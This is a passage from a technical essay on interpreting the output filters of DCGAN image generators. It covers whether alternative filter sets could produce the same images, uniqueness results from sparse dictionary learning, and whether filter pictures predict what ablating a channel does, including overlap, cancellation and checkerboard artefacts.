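where $s_j$ is a surviving activation in the chosen layer and $B_j$ is the pattern it contributes to the image. In the last layer before the image, the patterns are the output filters and are the same for every image. In an earlier layer, $B_j$ depends on which later activations survived, so the same activation can paint a different pattern in another image. Only the last layer has a dictionary in the strict sense of a fixed set of patterns.

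The output filters in this network look like eyes, noses, mouths and chins rather than edges. They are large compared with the image, since a 4 × 4 grid of positions covers the whole face. Xing and colleagues report that neither layer had meaningful filters without the top-$k$ rule. The look of output filters is a poor guide to how sparsely a generator uses them, because sparse activations can come with filters that look like parts of a face, and small filters can look like edges even in a generator that adds up dozens of them at every position.

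## Whether another set of filters could make the same images

If a very different set of output filters could produce the same images as a trained generator's own, the edges in a grid of filters would reveal little about how photographs are composed. Statisticians call part of a model identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. Output filters would be identifiable if any two generators with the same distribution of images must have the same filters, apart from trivial differences. Cohen and Gillis (2019) call a decomposition "essentially unique" in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* if every alternative differs from it only in the order and scale of the atoms.

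### A generator without ReLUs

Take a generator that only multiplies a Gaussian random vector by a matrix, $x = Wz$, so that each column of $W$ is a filter. If the entries of $z$ are independent with variance 1, the images are Gaussian with covariance $WW^\top$. Let $Q$ be any matrix that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, which means that $QQ^\top = I$. Then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W\,QQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

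The filters in $WQ$ therefore produce the same distribution of images as those in $W$. Here are two such sets for a row of four grey pixels.

| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Set 2 | 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.41, 1.41 |

With either set, the two left pixels share one Gaussian value of variance 2, and the two right pixels share an independent value with the same variance. Someone looking at Set 1 would conclude that the generator adds an edge to an even tone, while someone looking at Set 2 would conclude that it produces the two halves separately. Because both sets give the same distribution of images, no number of generated images could show which conclusion is right.

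*Understanding GANs* (Feizi, Farnia and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of generator on Gaussian data with covariance $K$. The generator minimises the second-order Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared difference possible when pairing generated with real data. If $z$ has $r$ entries, the best linear generator gives the PCA solution, in which the images have a covariance of rank $r$ with the same top $r$ eigenvalues and eigenvectors as $K$. This fixes the subspace that the filters span and the variance in every direction within it, but leaves the filters free to rotate. *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* (2018) reaches the same solution by minimising a quantity that depends only on second-order moments.

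The filters can be rotated freely because the coefficients are Gaussian. If each coefficient were instead zero nine times out of ten, Set 1 would occasionally produce a flat row or an edge, while Set 2 would occasionally produce a row with one half empty. The covariances would still agree, but the two collections of images would look clearly different.

### What the ReLU changes

The ReLU before a DCGAN's output layer prevents most rotations of the filters from producing the same images. Take a channel pair with values (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The second value is now −1 instead of 0, so the image would be different.

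Reordering the channels together with their filters never changes the image. Neither does multiplying a channel's activations by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its filter by $\alpha$, which works because $\text{ReLU}(\alpha u) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(u)$. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks as equivalent when they differ only in these two ways. According to *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021), rescaling also works for leaky ReLUs. Since $\alpha$ must be positive, neither change can replace a filter with its negative.

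*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that every architecture includes networks with no symmetries beyond these two, but also shows that some ReLU networks have more. Those networks form a set of positive measure, so randomly chosen weights have a nonzero chance of producing one.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) builds equivalent networks deliberately, for example by duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. If a channel just before the output layer were duplicated, both copies would always have the same activations, so only the sum of their filters would affect the images. For any pattern $D$, the filters $W_1 + D$ and $W_2 - D$ would give the same images as $W_1$ and $W_2$. An edge could therefore appear in the grid of filters as two faint edges, or as a patch of noise beside an edge with that noise subtracted. Exact duplicates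 are unlikely in a trained DCGAN, but if two channels have nearly identical activations, the difference between their filters can still vary widely with little effect on the images.

### More atoms than colour values

Results about ReLU symmetries apply only to networks that have the same layers and compute exactly the same function. They don't rule out different filters in a generator with another design, or in one that makes only nearly the same images. An overcomplete dictionary makes many such alternatives possible.

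Suppose atom $a_1$ brightens the left half of a patch, $a_2$ brightens the right half, and a third atom, $a_1 + a_2$, brightens all of it. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then give the same patch, as do (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and infinitely many other sets of nonnegative coefficients. A ReLU could output any of them, since none contains a negative number. A generator computes one combination for each random vector, but we can't tell which from the finished patch.

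How much room a generator has depends on the number of channels and the stride. Each grid position has one activation per channel and accounts for a square of $s \times s$ pixels in three colours, where $s$ is the stride, so

$$\text{atoms per colour value} = \frac{\text{channels}}{3s^2}$$

| Generator | Channels | Stride | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich | 64 | 2, set in the code | 5.3 |
| Ganz and Elad's DCGAN | 128 | 2, implied by the size of the composite atoms | 10.7 |
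| Allen-Zhu and Li's churches | 64 | 2, assumed | 5.3 |
| Dixit and colleagues | 64 | 2, assumed | 5.3 |

The assumption for the churches is fairly safe. For a related experiment on faces, Microsoft's *How can generative adversarial networks learn real-life distributions easily*, the post accompanying Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, lists hidden layers of 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 positions for images of 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 pixels.

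The output layer of Inkawhich's generator turns 65,536 activations into the 12,288 colour values of an image. If half of the activations are positive, those 32,768 can change in at least 20,480 independent directions without altering the image, and the activations stay positive as long as the changes are small.

The filters themselves can change just as drastically. Suppose every old filter $W_r$ is a sum of new filters $V_j$ with non-negative weights, $W_r = \sum_j M_{jr} V_j$. Then at each position

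$$\sum_r S_r[q]\, W_r = \sum_j \Big(\sum_r M_{jr}\, S_r[q]\Big) V_j$$

The sums in brackets are the new activations. A 1 × 1 convolution with weights $M$ computes them, and a ReLU leaves them unchanged because they can't be negative. Inserting this one layer and swapping the filters gives a generator that makes exactly the same image from every random vector.

The new filters can be noise. A 4 × 4 filter in three colours has 48 numbers, so any pattern is a combination of 48 linearly independent noise patterns, perhaps with some negative weights. A 49th filter, equal to minus the sum of the other 48, removes the need for negative weights. Because the 49 filters add up to zero, adding the same amount to all their weights changes nothing, and a large enough amount makes every weight non-negative. Inkawhich's generator has 64 channels, so the other 15 filters can be anything. With 128 channels,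 as in Ganz and Elad's DCGAN, the filters could simply be random. By Wendel's theorem on random directions, 128 noise filters could form every 4 × 4 colour pattern with non-negative weights with a probability of about 99.8%.

So the images alone do not determine the filters. A generator with edges in its filter grid has an exact counterpart with none, though the counterpart needs an extra layer. It is an open question whether a DCGAN of the usual depth could learn to make good images with noise filters. One activation in the original generator can also become as many as 48 in the counterpart, so even if the original used its filters sparsely, the counterpart would not.

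### When sparse coefficients fix the dictionary

Requiring sparsity can therefore exclude the noise dictionary. In *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved that a dictionary is unique if there are enough patches, each patch uses only a few atoms, and the patches together use the atoms in many combinations. Any other dictionary that describes all the patches as sparsely then has the same atoms, up to order and scale.

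For example, if each patch combines two atoms, all patches made from atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and all patches made from atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of atom 1. With enough patches in each plane, the planes can be identified from the data, and their intersections give the directions of the atoms.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, state the main condition, the spark condition. If each data point uses at most $k$ atoms, no two different sets of $k$-sparse coefficients may produce the same data point, which means that any $2k$ atoms must be linearly independent. The dictionary of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$ fails this for $k = 2$. Hillar and Sommer require the condition only of the true dictionary, whereas Aharon and colleagues also imposed conditions on any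 alternative dictionary. Cohen and Gillis remark that one of the earlier conditions practically means that "uniqueness is assumed from the start".

The guarantees require a great deal of data. The table gives numbers of patches sufficient for uniqueness with 64 atoms. The third column assumes that every combination of $k$ atoms occurs $k + 1$ times with random coefficients. The last column uses a later theorem from *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016), which requires only 64 well-chosen combinations but many more patches for each.

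| Atoms per patch ($k$) | Possible combinations | All combinations occur | Only 64 combinations occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,016 | 6,048 | 129,088 |
| 4 | 635,376 | 3.2 million | 122 million |
| 6 | 75 million | 525 million | 24 billion |

These requirements are easier to meet than they look. Radford and colleagues trained a DCGAN on just over 3 million bedroom photographs. At a stride of 2, each 64 × 64 picture has 1,024 grid positions, so the full set has about 3 billion. Hillar and Sommer also expect much less data to be enough in practice. Variety in the data is the more serious requirement. Cohen and Gillis give an example in which nine data points, with three values each, can be built from either of two entirely different dictionaries of three atoms, even though every point uses only two atoms. The example also disproves a uniqueness theorem published by other researchers. Such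 coincidences have probability zero when the points are random, but photographs are not random combinations of edges.

Garfinkle and Hillar bring the theory closer to real data in several ways. Their guarantee tolerates noise, and the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to the noise. It requires independence only among atoms in the combinations that occur, so a dictionary can contain an atom that is the sum of three others and still be recoverable. It also allows the learner to have more atoms than the data need, which matters for generators because a designer chooses the number of channels without knowing how many atoms photographs would need. Suppose the data come from 64 atoms, arranged in an 8 × 8 square, and each patch uses the eight atoms of one row or one column. Given enough such patches, a learner with 70 atoms would still recover at least 58 of the true ones. The number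 of atoms must have some limit, because a learner with as many atoms as patches could store each patch as an atom.

A DCGAN can't realistically meet the original spark condition. Any 49 filters at the same position are linearly dependent because each has only 48 numbers, so the condition fails once an image may use 25 activations, far fewer than one for each of the 1,024 positions in Inkawhich's images. A weaker condition such as Garfinkle and Hillar's could still hold if every position used only a few filters. Even then, two combinations with no activations in common could together use at most 12,288, one for each colour value. That limits each combination to six per position, while Inkawhich's generator begins training with about 32. Ganz and Elad's finding that an ordinary DCGAN is not sparse enough is therefore also evidence that these theorems don't apply to it.

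The theorems also apply only to alternative sets of filters that are equally sparse. If a trained DCGAN did use six filters per position, the theorems might rule out another sparse set, but not a generator that made the same images from dense activations and noise filters.

A unique dictionary also doesn't have to look like anything. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half as many numbers before sparse coding. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovered the familiar Gabor patterns, so the coefficients were right. Hillar and Sommer conclude that obvious structure in a dictionary should not be the only criterion of success.

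### Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem

*Forward Super-Resolution* contains a uniqueness argument made specifically for GANs. The sparse target generator that stands in for the source of the photographs has the layers

$$S_1 = \text{ReLU}(\text{Deconv}(z)), \qquad S_l = \text{ReLU}(\text{Deconv}(S_{l-1})), \qquad X_l = \text{Deconv}_{\text{output}}(S_l)$$

where Deconv is a transposed convolution and $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ are versions of one picture at increasing resolution. Allen-Zhu and Li call this structure, in which every hidden layer paints the picture at its own resolution, forward super-resolution.

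If the patches are $X = Ay$, with the filters as the columns $A_i$ and the activations in $y$, their moments of order $C$ are approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^{\otimes C}\big] \approx \sum_i A_i^{\otimes C}\; \mathbb{E}\big[y_i^C\big]$$

The left-hand side stands for the averages of all products of $C$ pixel values. According to Microsoft's post, this holds when the filters are almost orthogonal and $y$ is sparse enough, and matching the moments then determines $A$ up to the order of its columns.

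An example with two orthogonal atoms of length 1 shows why this works here and fails for the linear generator. The table compares how strongly the patches vary along one of the atoms and along the direction halfway between them. The coefficients have variance 1 in both rows. In the second row, each coefficient is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$.

| Coefficients | 2nd moment, along an atom | 2nd moment, halfway | 4th moment, along an atom | 4th moment, halfway |
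|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mostly zero | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6.5 |

Second moments are the same in every direction, so a generator that matches only correlations can use any rotation of the filters. With Gaussian coefficients, the fourth moments are also the same in every direction. With sparse coefficients, they are largest along the atoms, which distinguishes the atoms from rotations of them. The approximate formula gives 5 instead of 6.5 for the halfway direction because it leaves out patches in which both atoms are active. This omission matters less when the coefficients are sparser.

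The algorithm in the theorem works through the layers in order:

1. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, gives a rough first estimate of the output filters from statistics of real patches.
2. The generator and a purpose-built discriminator train in alternation until their truncated moments match. The generator's output filters are then close to the target's, in some order.
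3. The discriminator uses these filters to estimate the activations behind real pictures. At the first hidden layer, each activation has the form $\text{ReLU}(\alpha_i g_i - \beta_i)$, where $g_i$ is Gaussian. The moments of the activations determine $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and the correlations between the $g_i$.
4. For each further layer, the generator learns the output filters as in step 2 and then learns how features at one resolution turn into features at the next. The discriminator might check, for example, whether a certain black dot always becomes an eye in the larger picture.

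Step 3 determines the first hidden layer only up to a rotation. This rotation changes only which random vector produces which image, and the output filters stay the same.

By the theorem, this procedure learns the image distribution to any desired accuracy, using data and computing time that grow only polynomially with the image size and the accuracy. The generator also recovers the target's own output filters, which is more relevant to reading the filters as a dictionary.

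### From the theorem to a trained DCGAN

Several assumptions separate this setting from an ordinary DCGAN.

- *Orthonormal filters.* No generator in the table of ratios can meet this condition, since each has several times more filters than colour values per position.
- *Separate patches.* Because a DCGAN's stamps overlap, a patch cut from the image contains pieces of stamps that belong elsewhere.
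- *A target that fits exactly.* The theorem takes for granted that some generator of the right form produces real photographs without error. Microsoft's post acknowledges that when there is an error, it can pass from layer to layer and grow.
- *Layer-wise training.* The algorithm finishes one layer before it starts on the next, with real pictures at each resolution as a guide. A DCGAN trains all its layers together and sees only full-size pictures.
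- *Enormous dimensions.* The bounds contain polynomials in a parameter $k$ whose power may be as high as 100. Even $2^{100}$ has 31 digits, so the guarantee doesn't cover any generator that someone could build.

Layer-wise training is the least worrying of these assumptions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on faces one hidden layer at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next, and obtained fairly realistic pictures up to 64 × 64 pixels. They expect more complicated images to need joint training, so that the higher layers can correct the lower ones. The requirement of orthonormal filters is a more serious limitation, because it excludes overcomplete dictionaries, in which one patch has many decompositions. The theorem therefore proves uniqueness in a setting where different filters are much less likely to make the same images than in a real DCGAN.

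If photographs were sparse sums of nearly orthogonal patterns, a GAN could find those patterns efficiently, and its output filters would not be just an arbitrary choice among many possible sets. But edges in the filters are not proof that photographs are sparse sums, since correlations between pixels can produce edges too. Allen-Zhu and Li describe their work as preliminary and "far from capturing the full picture of GANs".

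A DCGAN's filters may be similar from one training run to the next, even though no theorem shows that they are unique. Training starts from small random weights and changes them gradually, so it may reach only a few of the many possible dictionaries. The first layers of Chowers and Weiss's classifiers, for example, had consistent statistics from one random start to the next. Finding out whether something similar happens in GANs would require comparing the filters of separately trained generators.

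## Whether a filter does in the image what its picture suggests

Whether or not other filters could make the same images, a trained generator has one particular set, and anyone with its weights can compute what each filter adds to an image. Before the tanh, the image is the bias plus one partial picture for each channel:

$$y = b + \sum_r P_r, \qquad P_r[p] = \sum_q S_r[q]\; W_r[p - s\,q]$$

$P_r$ is the feature map $S_r$ convolved with the filter $W_r$, but a grid of filters shows only $W_r$. Reading the grid is faithful if a reader can correctly predict from the picture of $W_r$ what $P_r$ looks like and how the finished image would change if $P_r$ were removed.

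### What ablation measures

Setting a channel's feature map to zero removes $P_r$ from the sum and leaves every other partial picture unchanged, because the channels entering the output layer don't feed into one another. So $y$ changes by exactly $P_r$, however many other channels are already off. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders of adding the channels, so it is also $P_r$.

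Replacing a feature map with its average can give a different result from setting it to zero. If a channel adds the same orange tint to every part of every image, setting it to zero removes the tint, but replacing it with its average changes nothing. Filters of uniform colour can therefore seem important when tested by zeroing and useless when tested by averaging.

These equalities hold only before the tanh. Suppose two channels each add 1 to a pixel and nothing else contributes. The finished value is tanh 2, or 0.96. Switching off either channel lowers it to 0.76, a change of 0.20, so the two ablation effects add up to only 0.40. The Shapley values add up to 0.96, because each is the average of a channel's effect when the other channel is on (0.20) and when it is off (0.76), which is 0.48.

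The tanh can change a pattern's colour, since it acts on red, green and blue separately. If a reddish pixel has the values 1.5, 0 and 0 before the tanh, adding a grey stamp of 0.5 raises the green and blue outputs by 0.46 but the red output by only 0.06, so the stamp appears blue-green. The tanh never reverses a change, though, because a larger sum always gives a larger value.

### Overlapping stamps of one filter

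Even before the tanh, a filter's picture doesn't determine what it adds to the image, because neighbouring copies of the filter overlap. The table shows two filters, each two pixels wide, at a stride of 1.

| Filter | Feature map | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, +1, 0, 0 |
| −1, +1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, 0, 0, 0, +1 |
| −1, +1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1, −1, −1, −1, +4 |
| +1, +1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 |

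A single activation produces the edge shown in the filter's picture. With a constant feature map, the bright half of each copy of the filter overlaps the dark half of the next and cancels it, so the edge disappears everywhere except at the two ends. With a steadily rising map, the same filter produces an even dark tone up to the border. The last filter would look like a plain bright patch in a grid of filter pictures, but its contribution to the image contains a soft edge because the feature map has a step.

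One number measures how much of a filter's strength survives this overlap:

$$\rho_r = \frac{\|P_r\|^2}{\|W_r\|^2 \sum_q S_r[q]^2}$$

The value is 1 if the stamps don't overlap and above 1 if they reinforce each other. For the edge filter on a constant map of $n$ activations, it is $1/n$, so the stamps almost entirely cancel out over a large even area.

Describing the patterns as sums of waves leads to the same result. Let $\omega$ be the speed at which a wave alternates, from 0 for a constant to $\pi$ for a wave that switches between light and dark at every pixel. Away from the borders, at a stride of 1,

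$$|\hat P(\omega)| = |\hat W(\omega)|\;|\hat S(\omega)|$$

where the hats stand for the strength of each wave. For the filter (−1, +1), $|\hat W(\omega)| = 2\,|\sin(\omega/2)|$, which is 0 for a constant and 2 for the fastest wave. A constant feature map contains only $\omega = 0$, where this filter has no effect. The filter limits which waves a channel can paint, and the feature map determines which of those it does paint.

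### Channels that cancel each other

Partial pictures from different channels can also cancel. This is almost unavoidable in Inkawhich's generator, because it has no bias and its activations can't be negative. A mid-grey pixel has the value 0, so the positive and negative contributions to it must cancel exactly, unless all the channels that reach it are inactive or have zero weights there. About half of the activations are positive when training starts, so every grey area at that point comes from many stamps cancelling out.

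The ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{\big\|\sum_r P_r\big\|^2}{\sum_r \|P_r\|^2}$$

measures how much the channels cancel. It is 1 when the partial pictures are orthogonal to one another, and close to 0 when they largely cancel. If one channel paints (2, −2) and another (−1.9, 1.9), the image contains only (0.1, −0.1), and $\kappa$ is about 0.001. The two filters' pictures may describe both partial pictures correctly, but the image contains neither pattern at anything like its full strength. Switching off one channel makes the other's pattern appear, so an ablation can reveal something that was invisible in the original image.

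### The near-empty filters

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found what looks like this kind of cancellation in their chair generator. Some of the feature maps entering its output layer had regular grid patterns with no obvious connection to chairs. These maps belonged to filters that look nearly empty in the published grid of filters, such as the third and tenth in the first row, and their pictures suggest that they should add almost nothing.

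To find out, Dosovitskiy and colleagues set those feature maps to zero and generated a chair again. The new image had high-frequency artefacts (fine, regular patterns that don't belong in the picture). They concluded that the near-empty filters compensate for artefacts caused by the fixed filter size and by enlarging the feature maps on a regular grid.

This is the best direct evidence that a filter's picture can be a bad guide to its function, but the demonstration is small. The published figure shows one chair with all the selected maps switched off together, and it doesn't show the effect of switching off the same number of ordinary channels. The demonstration also didn't use the paper's most accurate network, which has an extra convolution after each enlargement step. The extra convolutions might leave less for the output filters to correct.

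A separate result from Dixit and colleagues makes it more plausible that faint filters can matter. In small digit classifiers trained without a penalty on the weights, they found almost no correlation between the average size of a neuron's weights and its Shapley value. The correlation was higher in networks with more neurons than the task needed and in networks trained with the penalty.

### Where checkerboard patterns come from

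Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace these common checkerboard artefacts to the way a transposed convolution overlaps copies of its filter. If the filter's width isn't divisible by the stride, some pixels receive more copies than others. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, the pixels in a row alternate between one copy and two. In a two-dimensional image, the counts along the two axes multiply, so some pixels receive four copies and others only one.

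Suitable weights can correct the imbalance. On a constant feature map, the filter (1, 1, 1) produces 1, 2, 1, 2, while (1, 2, 1) produces 2 everywhere. Odena and colleagues found that networks have difficulty learning this balance in practice, especially when several channels interact.

A DCGAN's usual filter width of 4 and stride of 2 give every pixel the same number of stamps, but Odena and colleagues report that such layers often learn to produce artefacts. When one row of a filter is stamped across a constant feature map, every other pixel receives the first and third weights, and the pixels between them receive the second and fourth, so the output alternates if the two pairs have different sums.

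| Filter | First + third | Second + fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | even tone |
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| −1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | stripes |

In a grid, both lower filters would look like edges, with the step in a slightly different place in each. Over an even area, one disappears and the other covers it with stripes.

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, describe the same problem in terms of frequencies. They treat the layer as zero insertion followed by convolution, and prove that inserting the zeros copies the feature map's spectrum into the high frequencies. A constant map of 1s becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant 0.5 plus an alternation at the highest possible frequency. The filter has to suppress this copy, but training is not guaranteed to produce one that does. They found bright spots in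 the spectrum of a face made by an image-translation GAN and matched them to the generator's two successive enlargement steps.

Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, state the condition a single filter must meet to avoid checkerboards. At a stride of 2, it must be a 2 × 2 block of equal weights convolved with some other filter. This leaves a 4 × 4 filter with nine free numbers per colour instead of 16. They consider the condition difficult to satisfy exactly through training, so they use a fixed smoothing layer. Judging by example images, this layer suppressed the checkerboards in a GAN trained on CelebA faces.

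Several experiments implicate the enlargement method itself:

- Odena and colleagues found artefacts in generators with random weights, before any training. With transposed convolution only in the last layer, the artefacts repeated every two pixels. With it in the last two layers, some also repeated every four.
- When they enlarged the feature maps by copying each value to its neighbours and then applied an ordinary convolution, the artefacts disappeared.
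- *Statistics of deep generated images* finds spikes in the power spectrum of generated images that match the spectrum of the periodic pattern from transposed convolution. Replacing those layers with sub-pixel convolution, which needs no inserted zeros, removed the spikes.

The discriminator can also contribute. Odena and colleagues tested generators that were biased neither towards nor against checkerboards. Strong artefacts appeared when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild ones when that layer was an ordinary convolution. Some of the fine structure in a GAN's output filters may therefore reflect the discriminator's design rather than the photographs.

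*Mi-Ripple* (2026), a paper on repairing images after repeated AI editing, points out that synthesis, resizing and watermarking can all produce regular patterns in a finished image, and that the output's spectrum alone can't show which of them did. An ablation can at least show whether a particular channel adds the pattern or removes it.

### How a faint filter can remove stripes

Not every filter has to meet Kinoshita and Kiya's condition, because one channel can correct another. For example, the filter (−1, 1, 1, 1) with an activation of 1 at every position produces the stripes 0, 2, 0, 2. A second filter, (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05), with an activation of 10 everywhere, produces 1, −1, 1, −1, and the two add up to an even tone of 1. If both filters were displayed on the same scale, the second would have a twentieth of the first one's contrast and look nearly empty. Yet setting its feature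 map to zero would bring back the stripes, much as in the chair experiment.

In this example, both feature maps are constant. A grid pattern in a feature map, like those in the chair generator, would be consistent with an artefact with a longer period. Two positions in the last feature map correspond to four pixels in the image, the spacing that Odena and colleagues found for artefacts from the second-to-last layer.

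In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested whether learned filters can compensate at all. They trained generators without a discriminator to reproduce ten images from ten fixed random vectors. With zero insertion and a squared-error loss, the images tended to show checkerboard patterns. When they added a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum, which penalises errors in weak frequencies more heavily, the excess at the highest frequencies disappeared. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) also notes that the convolution after the enlargement can suppress or amplify high frequencies.

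A network can therefore compensate, but how much it learns to do so depends on the loss. According to Schwarz and colleagues, plain squared error penalises weak frequencies only slightly. The chair generator was trained on squared error, so it probably corrects the larger artefacts and leaves some smaller ones. But these experiments don't show that the output filters make the correction, since any convolution after an enlargement step could do part of it.

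### Contributions measured in a face generator

The Shapley values that Dixit and colleagues estimated for their DCGAN are contributions measured in an actual GAN. The value for filter $i$ is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

where $V(S)$ is the generator's output when only the filters in the set $S$ are working, $R$ runs over all orderings of the $n$ filters, and $S_i(R)$ contains the filters that come before $i$. With 1,987 filters there are far too many orderings to try, so they used a random sample. They switched a filter off by setting its output to zero.

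Dixit and colleagues point out that edges and textures come from the later layers of their generator, whereas in a classifier they come from the first layers. This neither confirms nor refutes the reading of output filters as edges, because Dixit and colleagues count filters by outgoing channel, so their filter for red includes a part of every pattern in the grid. A filter in the layer before contributes a feature map stamped with an output filter, so any edges in that contribution may come from either the map or the output filter, as with the plain bright patch in the first table.

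Switching off filters in all layers also changes what the Shapley values measure. A channel can add to the red values only while the filter for red is on, and in random orderings that filter comes before the channel half the time. Even without the tanh and with all the earlier layers intact, the channel would therefore get credit for only half of the red in $P_r$, and the filter for red would get the other half.

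Dixit and colleagues then grouped filters with correlated contributions and switched off whole groups. They used the absolute value of the correlation, so two filters that paint opposite patterns count as similar and can end up in the same group. They show one example for each of four ablations:

- Without a group for brown hair, the person became blond.
- Without a group for blond hair, the person became brunette.
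- Without a group for teeth, an open smile became a smile with closed lips.
- Without the groups for eyes and teeth, the lips closed but a strange dark shape surrounded the eyes.

They attribute the realistic replacement for the teeth to adversarial training. Subtraction may be enough to explain the change in hair colour, since if one group of filters darkens hair and the other brightens it, removing either would have the opposite effect. The closed lips are harder to explain by subtraction alone, and suggest that later layers turned the altered activations into a different mouth. All four ablations show that groups of filters have specific effects on a face, but nobody predicted those effects from pictures of the filters. As Dixit and colleagues say, their method identifies what a unit does but not how it does it.

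### Where a channel is active and what it paints

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined a larger generator, a Progressive GAN with 14 internal convolutional layers, trained on photographs of living rooms. They enlarged each channel's feature map to the size of the image, kept the areas of high activation, and measured how well these overlapped with the objects and materials that a separate network had marked in the image. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, while channels from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

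This fits the idea that layers near the output handle small local patterns, but it only describes where channels are active. A channel could be active along every edge in the picture and still add something else there, such as a correction to another channel's stripes. The output filters in this generator can't produce the edges, because it is a Progressive GAN, which ends in a 1 × 1 convolution, so each output filter is a single colour.

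Bau and colleagues also ran ablations, though in layer 4, far from the output. They switched off the 20 of 512 channels that were most active in images with visible flaws. On images in which those channels were highly active, FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it almost unchanged, at 43.17. The chair experiment needs a similar control with randomly chosen channels.

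In layer 4, the effect of a channel depends on its surroundings. When Bau and colleagues activated the same 20 door channels at different places in pictures of churches, doors appeared on buildings, matching each building's style, but not in the sky or on trees. At the output layer, an activation adds the same stamp everywhere, and only the tanh and the other stamps affect how visible it is. Ablations in the middle of a generator therefore don't show whether pictures of output filters are faithful.

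Output filters depend heavily on the activations they receive, as a failed experiment in *Forward Super-Resolution* shows. Allen-Zhu and Li tried to train only a generator's last two layers, and enlarged the network to give those layers more random features. The discriminator's loss still quickly fell to zero, and the generator stopped learning.

Trainable output filters are not enough to make a good image. But because training broke down, we can't tell from this experiment how good the images would have been with the best possible weights in the last two layers. A picture of the failed generator's output filters would have been useful. If they looked like edges too, we would know that a generator can have edge-like filters and still make terrible images.

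### Predicting ablations from pictures

The most direct test of faithfulness would be to use the picture of each filter to predict the effect of ablating its channel, and then score the predictions. No published study appears to have done this for a GAN's output layer. The predictions must not use the feature maps, because a filter and its feature map together give $P_r$ exactly, so the test would only confirm the arithmetic.

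For a generator with 64 output filters, the test could have four steps:

1. Choose a display rule and write down a prediction for each filter: how strong its contribution will be compared with the others, its main colour, its orientation, and whether it will paint an even tone, an edge or a fine pattern.
2. Generate 1,000 images, set one channel at a time to zero, and record the change before and after the tanh.
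3. Measure the same properties in the recorded changes with a program.
4. Score the predictions, and score them again after shuffling them among the channels.

The shuffled score is the baseline because, if most of the changes contain edges, "edge" will be a correct prediction for almost any channel, whatever its picture looks like. People could also do a matching version of the test, in which they see part of one recorded change and choose which of the 64 filters caused it. Guessing would be right about 1.6% of the time.

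Predictions of strength would probably do worst, because a filter's strength depends on the size of its activations as well as its weights. A fairer version would multiply each filter by its channel's average activation, which adds one number per channel but no information about where the activations are.

The ratios $\rho_r$ and $\kappa$ would help explain a bad score. If $\rho_r$ is close to 0 for many channels, overlapping stamps of the same filter erase most of what its picture shows. If $\rho_r$ is close to 1 but $\kappa$ is close to 0, the filters may predict the partial pictures well, but the partial pictures mostly cancel before they reach the image. Filters that look nearly empty should have a separate score, since a few badly mispredicted channels could have little effect on an average over 64 channels.

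The test requires no new training. The earlier layers need to run only once per image, and the output layer has 3,072 weights, so an ordinary laptop could run all 64,000 ablations.

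## Whether different generators share the same filters

Even a perfect score on such a test would apply to only one trained network. If edges and colours are building blocks of photographs, and not just what one training run arrived at, separately trained generators should have the same filters. "The same" can mean three things here:

- *The same span.* Every filter of one generator is a weighted sum of the other generator's filters.
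- *The same atoms.* Each filter has a counterpart in the other generator, apart from order and scale.
- *Interchangeable in use.* One generator can paint with the other's filters and still make good images.

The dictionary reading requires different generators to share the same atoms, which is a much stronger claim than that their filters have the same span. For example, a vertical and a horizontal edge of 2 × 2 pixels span the same plane as the two diagonal edges, because the diagonals are their sum and difference. But the cosine similarity between a diagonal edge and a vertical or horizontal one (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) is at most 0.71.

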